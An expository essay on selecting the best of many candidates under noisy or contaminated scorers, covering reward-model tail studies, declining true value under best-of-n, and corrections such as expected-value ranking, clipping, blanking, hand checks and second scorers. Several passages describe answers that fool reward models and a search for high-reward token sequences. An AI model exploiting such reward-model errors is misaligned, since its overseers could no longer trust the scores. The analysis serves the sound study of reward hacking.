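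A checker's error rate also depends on which model writes the answers, because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews a result in which a checker without access to the correct solution rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent of those from a strong one. Developers who measure f on an old model and then switch to a better one may therefore set n far too high.

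### The tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues investigated whether the errors of real reward models are heavy-tailed, using two open models: a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant and the larger Starling-7B. They couldn't observe the errors directly, so they examined the rewards, because a light-tailed reward strongly suggests a light-tailed error. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (words and word fragments), each 1,024 tokens long, and 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens that Llama 7B-chat had written from random beginnings.

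Kwa and colleagues compared the rewards with normal and exponential distributions on probability plots and calculated the Hill estimator, which estimates 1/α for a power law with exponent α by averaging the logarithms of the ratios of the k largest values to the next largest value. If the tail follows a power law, the estimate stabilizes as k varies. For the texts from Llama it did not stabilize, and the rewards looked approximately normal. The smaller reward model's scores for random tokens also looked normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier and a Hill estimate of about 0.20 for the highest values. They concluded that both reward models are probably light-tailed.

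They also searched directly for high-reward token sequences by replacing tokens step by step. The best sequence they found scored only moderately well, and Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. If a trained model used it for 1 per cent of its answers, the average reward would rise by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. Best of n would need about 1.7 million answers to reach that divergence, and would raise the average reward far more.

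Samples of this size can provide little evidence about a very rare contaminant. At a mixture weight of 0.1 per cent, 16,000 texts contain about 16 contaminated ones. If the contaminant is normal and ten times as wide as the core, five or six of them should score more than four core standard deviations above average, compared with at most one clean text. A probability plot would probably show this. If the contaminant is only three times as wide, just one or two should score that high, which is easy to miss. At a weight of 0.01 per cent, the sample has a 20 per cent chance of containing no contaminated text, and at 0.001 per cent the chance is 85 per cent.

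Light-tailed errors don't rule out a decline in true value. Gao and colleagues found that selection eventually lowers the gold reward, while Kwa and colleagues' theorem implies that true value can grow without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the difference is that the errors depend on true value, since answers with large errors may have features that people dislike. They also consider the possibility that OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, have heavier tails than open ones. The theorem covers only the limit of extreme selection, so the two findings could also be reconciled if errors are independent of true value but a few come from a wider, still light-tailed distribution, as in Tukey's contaminated normal.

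Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, shows how easily such measurements can mislead. The study used automatic toxicity ratings of texts from four language models and did not examine reward models. It estimated the tail index, which is 0 for an exponential tail and 1/α for a power law. With 2,000 texts per condition, adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to raise the index from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 texts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. The smaller samples had passed a standard test of fit. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 requires at least 1,570 tail observations per sample. At a mixture weight of 0.1 per cent, collecting that many contaminated texts would require about 1.6 million texts.

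Zhou found light tails in the 30,000 ratings per model after converting them from probabilities to log-odds, with estimated tail indices between −0.18 and 0. Before the conversion, the indices were 0.9 to 1.2, which misleadingly suggested very heavy tails.

This conversion preserves the order of the scores, so it can't change which answer best-of-n selects, yet it changed the conclusion about the tail. The tail of the scores alone therefore can't establish whether the top-scoring answers are good. *Whether or Where?* also supports this. It tested which measurements predict where a limit on n improves accuracy on new data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the spread of scores in the tail achieved 0.36, compared with 0.98 for the share of correct answers among the top scorers and 0.97 for ordinary pairwise accuracy.

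### Contamination or gradual drift

Quality can also decline at high scores without a rare group of answers that fool the reward model. Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to longer answers, and extra length improves answers only up to a point, then makes them worse. Let the score be the length x in standard deviations, and let the quality be x − x²/6. Quality peaks at 1.5 when the score is 3, and every answer with a score of 5 has a quality of only 0.83.

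Answers at a given high score vary much more under contamination than under drift. In the earlier example with k = 10 and 1 per cent contamination, half the candidates at a score of 5.17 are clean, with an average true value of 2.6, and the other half are contaminated, with an average of about 0.05. A researcher examining the top-scoring answers should therefore find two groups under contamination but only one under drift. If correctness is the only measure of quality, any set of answers splits into right and wrong, so the groups must also differ in some other way to indicate contamination, such as one group sharing a trick or formatting error.

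The Python results in *Whether or Where?* look more like drift. Wrong programs among the top scorers were about 13 per cent longer than other wrong programs, slightly more likely to run without syntax errors and less likely to contain examples or tests. These are modest differences in polish, and there is no sign of a single trick that raises scores. But the comparison covers the whole top eighth of answers, so it could easily miss a group that makes up one answer in a thousand.

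Yu and colleagues' results fit contamination somewhat better. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers, and lowered an answer's score when the prediction was poor. On GSM8K, this shrank the drop between the peak and n = 512 from 7.7 to 1.5 percentage points, so most of the harmful picks were recognisably unusual. But drift could also explain this, because the longest answers are unusual too.

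Pairwise accuracy gives a quicker indication. In the right-or-wrong example, the scorer orders 99.9 per cent of pairs correctly, because fooling answers are too rare to affect the figure. The scorers with clear declines in the table above ordered only 39 to 58 per cent correctly, so rare contamination is not their main problem. High pairwise accuracy does not rule out a decline, however. In one simulation in *Whether or Where?*, the worst candidates had the noisiest scores, and expected true value clearly declined as n grew even though pairwise accuracy was 83 per cent.

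The most direct test would be to change the fooling rate, for example by adding known fooling answers to a sample in varying proportions. If the model is right 10 per cent of the time (c = 10 per cent), a tenfold increase in the fooling rate should lower the best n by about 22 and move the collapse to a tenth of its previous n. Drift gives no reason to expect these proportions. The position of the peak is uninformative unless c is measured separately. With a fooling rate of 0.1 per cent, the peak is at 44 answers when c is 10 per cent but at 6 when c is 70 per cent.

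Changing the language model instead would be a less reliable test, because it can change both the rate of correct answers and the kind of mistakes at once. The Python programs that Eurus-7B ranked highest were correct 13 percentage points more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, and 13 points less often than average when Claude 3 Haiku did.

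## Correcting scores for contamination

The losses from searching too long all come from choosing the candidate with the highest raw score. Someone who knows the noise distribution can avoid these losses by using the same scores to rank candidates by m(s), their expected true value given score s.

### Ranking by expected value

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) describe the general problem that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value tend to be disappointed, because a high estimate is partly the result of error. They recommend starting from a prior distribution of true values, using Bayes' rule to calculate each option's expected true value, and choosing the option with the highest result. They call this "disciplined skepticism". An essay about their result, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, describes the remedy as conceptually very simple.

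If the noise is normal and equally wide for all candidates, the correction lowers the winner's expected value but doesn't change which candidate wins. With contaminated noise, it can also change the winner.

When candidates are ranked by m(s), the expected true value of the pick is the average, over many searches, of the highest m(s) among the n candidates. Adding a candidate can't lower the highest m(s), so the expected true value never falls as n grows. No other rule that uses only the scores does better on average.

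In the example with τ = σ = 1, k = 10 and 1 per cent contamination, choosing the best of 1,000 candidates by raw score gives an expected true value of 0.24, while choosing by m(s) gives 1.89. A larger pool would add almost nothing, because m(s) peaks at 1.90. If the contaminant is heavy-tailed, the height of the peak is a strict cap. With the normal contaminant used here, m(s) passes 1.90 again only at scores that no realistic search would reach. Making contamination ten times rarer would raise the peak to 2.36, so a search already close to the cap gains more from better measurement than from more candidates.

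In Neyman's health trials with log-normal noise widths, the cap is 0.57, which he remarked is too low to place any intervention in the top quarter. Among four interventions picked at random, there is a 74 per cent chance that at least one has a quality above 0.57, but the trials can't show which one.

Expected true value is not always the right thing to rank by. *Invidious Comparisons* (2020) considers how to choose a group of limited size that contains the candidates with the largest true values. It questions ranking by expected value for this, and discusses ranking by the probability that a candidate belongs in the top group. In the example above, expected true value peaks at a score of 4.29, but the probability of belonging to the best 1 per cent peaks at 4.7, where it is 39 per cent. Someone who needs an exceptional candidate should therefore accept a somewhat greater risk of contamination.

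### Clipping and blanking

Engineers often use simpler corrections, because calculating m(s) for every reading can be too slow or because the circuit must handle large readings before it digitises them. Clipping replaces every score above a limit with the limit itself, while blanking replaces it with zero, the prior mean.

Banelli derives the limits that minimise the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the estimate and the true value. In the notation used here, the clipping limit L solves

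L = τ² · f(L)/P(S ≥ L)

The right-hand side is T(L), the average true value of all candidates who score at least L. This makes sense because a slightly higher limit raises the estimate for all these candidates, which reduces the error only if their average true value is above the limit. To solve the equation, Banelli puts a first guess into the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess and repeats. For blanking, this procedure moves away from the solution, so he takes small steps in the opposite direction.

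These devices pass smaller readings through unchanged, which suits a signal much stronger than the background noise. When τ = σ, it is better to multiply the scores by the clean slope b₀ as well. The clipping limit L and the blanking limit B then solve

b₀·L = T(L) and m(B) = b₀·B/2

For 1 per cent contamination and k = 10, L is 2.9 and B is 5.2. The mean squared error is 0.513 with the exact curve, 0.515 with blanking and 0.525 with clipping. It is 0.75 if an analyst applies the clean slope to every score without a limit.

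Whether clipping or blanking suits the noise better depends on how far m(s) falls after its peak. In this example it falls almost to 0, so blanking is closer to the exact curve. In Neyman's trials with noise widths of 1 and 3, it falls only from 0.64 to 0.52, so clipping is closer. Banelli finds the same division in radio noise, where clipping suits moderately frequent interference and blanking suits rare, very strong interference. In his calculations and simulations, at least one of the two was always nearly as accurate as the exact curve.

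A small mean squared error over all scores doesn't guarantee a good choice among the highest scores. The table gives the expected true value of the pick in the same example.

| Candidates | Highest raw score | Clipped at 2.9, ties broken at random | Blanked above 5.2 | Highest m(s) | Highest score, no contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 1.34 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.61 |
| 100 | 1.27 | 1.44 | 1.66 | 1.67 | 1.77 |
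| 200 | 1.03 | 1.45 | 1.75 | 1.77 | 1.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 1.45 | 1.76 | 1.89 | 2.29 |

Clipping leaves the top scorers tied. Of 1,000 candidates, about 24 score above the limit of 2.9, and about four of those are contaminated. Choosing one of the 24 at random gives an expected true value of 1.45. Breaking the tie by raw score would bring back the original problem, because it would pick the same winner as without clipping.

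Blanking has a different weakness in very large pools. The highest remaining score is just below the limit of 5.2, where expected true value has dropped to 1.30. For selection, the limit should be 4.29, where m(s) peaks. Lowering it raises the result for 1,000 candidates from 1.76 to 1.87, but increases the mean squared error.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) makes a similar point about randomised experiments. It distinguishes regret, the value lost by not choosing the best option, from two versions of the winner's curse, the tendency to overestimate whichever option comes out on top. The best correction depends on which of these the decision-maker wants to reduce.

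### Redescending estimators

Statisticians who average measurements arrived at the same shapes. Many of their estimators find the centre of the data by balancing the pull of all observations. A function ψ(x) gives the pull of an observation at distance x from the centre. For the ordinary average, ψ(x) = x, so a single distant observation can move the result by any amount. Huber's best-known estimator limits the pull to a constant beyond a certain distance, just as clipping does. A redescending estimator lets the pull rise, then fall back to zero. Tukey's biweight, for example, uses

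ψ(x) = x · [1 − (x/r)²]² for |x| below r, and 0 beyond r

Observations beyond r have no influence, while moderately distant ones keep some. This gradual decline has an advantage over deleting everything beyond a limit, because an observation just inside the limit may already be doubtful.

In large samples, the most efficient pull function ψ for estimating the centre of a distribution with density f is −d/ds log f(s). By the log-density formula, m(s) is τ² times this function when true values are normal. The expected-value curve for selection therefore has the same shape as the best pull function for averaging. It falls back to zero if the contaminant has a power-law tail, but not with Tukey's contaminated normal.

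*A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) applies these ideas to Bayesian estimates. Giving each observation an adjustable weight bounds its influence and can produce a redescending estimator. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) describes a "grey zone" of moderately distant observations, which keep some influence because they may or may not be outliers. In the district with 10 per cent contamination, a class that scores 8 points above average has a 55 per cent probability of having had a wrong answer key, so it falls in this zone.

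Robots and vehicles face this problem with every sensor reading. They often estimate their position with a Kalman filter, which predicts the position and then corrects the prediction in proportion to the difference between the actual and predicted readings. Few engineers truly believe that sensor errors are normal. As Wüthrich, Garcia Cifuentes and colleagues (2015) point out in *Robust Gaussian Filtering using a Pseudo Measurement*, an engineer who did would have to bet at odds of 7 × 10¹⁴ to 1 that a reading will not be off by more than 8 standard deviations.

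In one simulation, 90 per cent of the readings have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the rest have Cauchy errors with a scale of 10. For readings above about 5, the expected position returns to the prediction. A standard filter that assumes only normal errors follows every outlier. One that includes the Cauchy errors does no better, because it uses only the mean and variance of the errors. The Cauchy variance is infinite, so the filter gives every reading zero weight.

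The contaminated normal has a finite variance, but shrinking all scores by the same factor also increases the error there. In the example with 1 per cent contamination, the best straight line has a slope of about one third and a mean squared error of 0.67, compared with 0.513 for the exact curve.

Wüthrich and colleagues instead transform each reading with a function based on an approximation to m(s) before passing it to the filter. The rest of the filter needs only minor changes. They criticise the common practice of discarding distant readings, because engineers have no rigorous way to choose the threshold and lose any information in those readings. Banelli's equation for the blanking limit gives a rigorous way to choose the threshold, but only if the engineer knows the noise parameters.

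### Estimating the mixture weight

Banelli assumes that the receiver has already estimated those parameters perfectly, and cites other work on how to estimate them. A radio receiver can collect plenty of data for this because it picks up noise continuously, but a person choosing among a few dozen candidates usually can't.

The probability that a pool of N candidates contains at least one contaminated score is 1 − (1 − ε)^N. It reaches 95 per cent when N is about 3/ε, or 300 candidates at ε = 1 per cent. The expected true value under best of n peaks earlier, at 53 candidates, or at 30 by the simple rule. Only 26 per cent of pools of 30 and 41 per cent of pools of 53 contain a contaminated score. Most people who search at the best n will therefore see no contamination, even though it is the reason to stop there.

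A contaminated score may not stand out from the rest of its pool. With k = 10, about a third of contaminated scores are within 4.29 of the average, where they look ordinary. A pool needs about 450 candidates to have a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one contaminated score beyond that distance, in either direction. A pool that large should also contain about one clean score that far out.

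An organisation that runs many small searches with the same scorer can pool the results. It should remeasure a random sample, because it can't tell wide noise from unusually variable true values using the scores alone. If 300 randomly chosen candidates show no contamination, ε is probably below 1 per cent, by the same calculation as before, but a rate of one in 1,000 is still quite possible. Rarer contamination is harder to measure, as with the reward models whose tails Kwa and colleagues examined.

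Suppose the true rate is 1 per cent and someone who chooses by raw score sets n according to a wrong estimate.

| Believed mixture weight | Number of candidates searched | Expected true value of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1.04 |
| 1% (correct) | 53 | 1.34 |
| 0.1% | 350 | 0.71 |

The loss from underestimating ε by a factor of ten is about twice the loss from overestimating it by the same factor. Ranking by m(s) is less sensitive to these errors. In a very large pool, either error leads to choosing a candidate near the wrong peak, but even after an underestimate, that candidate's expected true value is 1.39, compared with 1.34 for raw scores at the best possible n. Someone with only a rough idea of ε should therefore correct the ranking, not just limit the search, and should assume a rate at the upper end of the plausible range.

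### Checking the top picks by hand

A hand check can replace much of this calculation. The district could look up which answer key the marking machine used for the top-scoring class. If the machine used the wrong key, the district moves on to the next-highest-scoring class, and stops at the first class with a valid score.

With 1,000 candidates and 1 per cent contamination, about ten scores are contaminated, and on average about three of these are above the highest clean score. Checking candidates from the top score down with a perfect test therefore finds the highest-scoring clean one after about four checks on average, and its expected true value is 2.29 instead of 0.24. This exceeds the cap of 1.90 because the test adds information that the scores don't contain.

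Checking takes more work as the pool grows. Among 100,000 candidates, roughly 270 contaminated scores would be above the highest clean one, while the expected true value of the pick would rise only to 3.1. Because a clean measurement almost never produces a score of 15, the checker can save effort by skipping the scores that are almost certainly contaminated and starting where clean ones become plausible.

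Imperfect checks provide only part of the gain. If a check detects contamination only nine times in ten, the final pick from 1,000 candidates is contaminated about 28 per cent of the time, and its expected true value is about 1.7.

Hand checks of only the top scorers also overestimate ε. In the pool of 1,000, about three of the four checked candidates are contaminated, although the rate in the whole pool is 1 per cent. Someone who mistook 75 per cent for the overall rate might discard a useful scoring method.

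### Adding a second scorer

If two scorers each fail on a share ε of candidates and their failures are independent, both fail on a given candidate with probability ε². At ε = 1 per cent, this is one candidate in 10,000.

The benefit depends on how people combine the scores. Averaging them halves the size of the errors but nearly doubles the contamination rate, to 1.99 per cent, because the average is contaminated whenever either score is. Ranking by the lower score works better against large upward errors, because if one scorer rates a candidate far too high, the other's sound score is used. A good candidate may drop out if one scorer rates it far too low, but this matters little when there are many others. Large errors can raise a candidate's lower score to the top only if both scorers err upwards, which happens to at most one candidate in 40,000 when errors are symmetric and independent.

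Failures with a common cause, such as a machine that misreads the same class code on both tests, remove most of this protection. Let q be the share of each scorer's failures that both scorers have in common, and let the rest occur independently. Both then fail with a probability of about

qε + (1 − q)²ε²

At ε = 1 per cent and q = 10 per cent, the joint failure rate is 0.11 per cent, about eleven times the rate for fully independent failures. If the pair behaves like a single scorer with that failure rate, the best n is a few hundred instead of about 2,700. The first term is larger once q exceeds roughly ε, so for reliable scorers even a small overlap accounts for most of the joint rate. A third scorer lowers the joint rate further only if it avoids the shared failures. Three scorers with fully independent failures would all fail on one candidate in a million, but if all three share the same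 tenth of their failures, they still fail together on one in 1,000.

Joint failures are too rare to count directly. If they occur at a rate of one in 10,000, a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one requires about 30,000 candidates. Running the second scorer on known failures of the first is much easier. If the second scorer also fails on 10 per cent of the first scorer's failures, a sample of 30 gives a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one joint failure. If the failures are independent and ε is 1 per cent, the chance is only 26 per cent.
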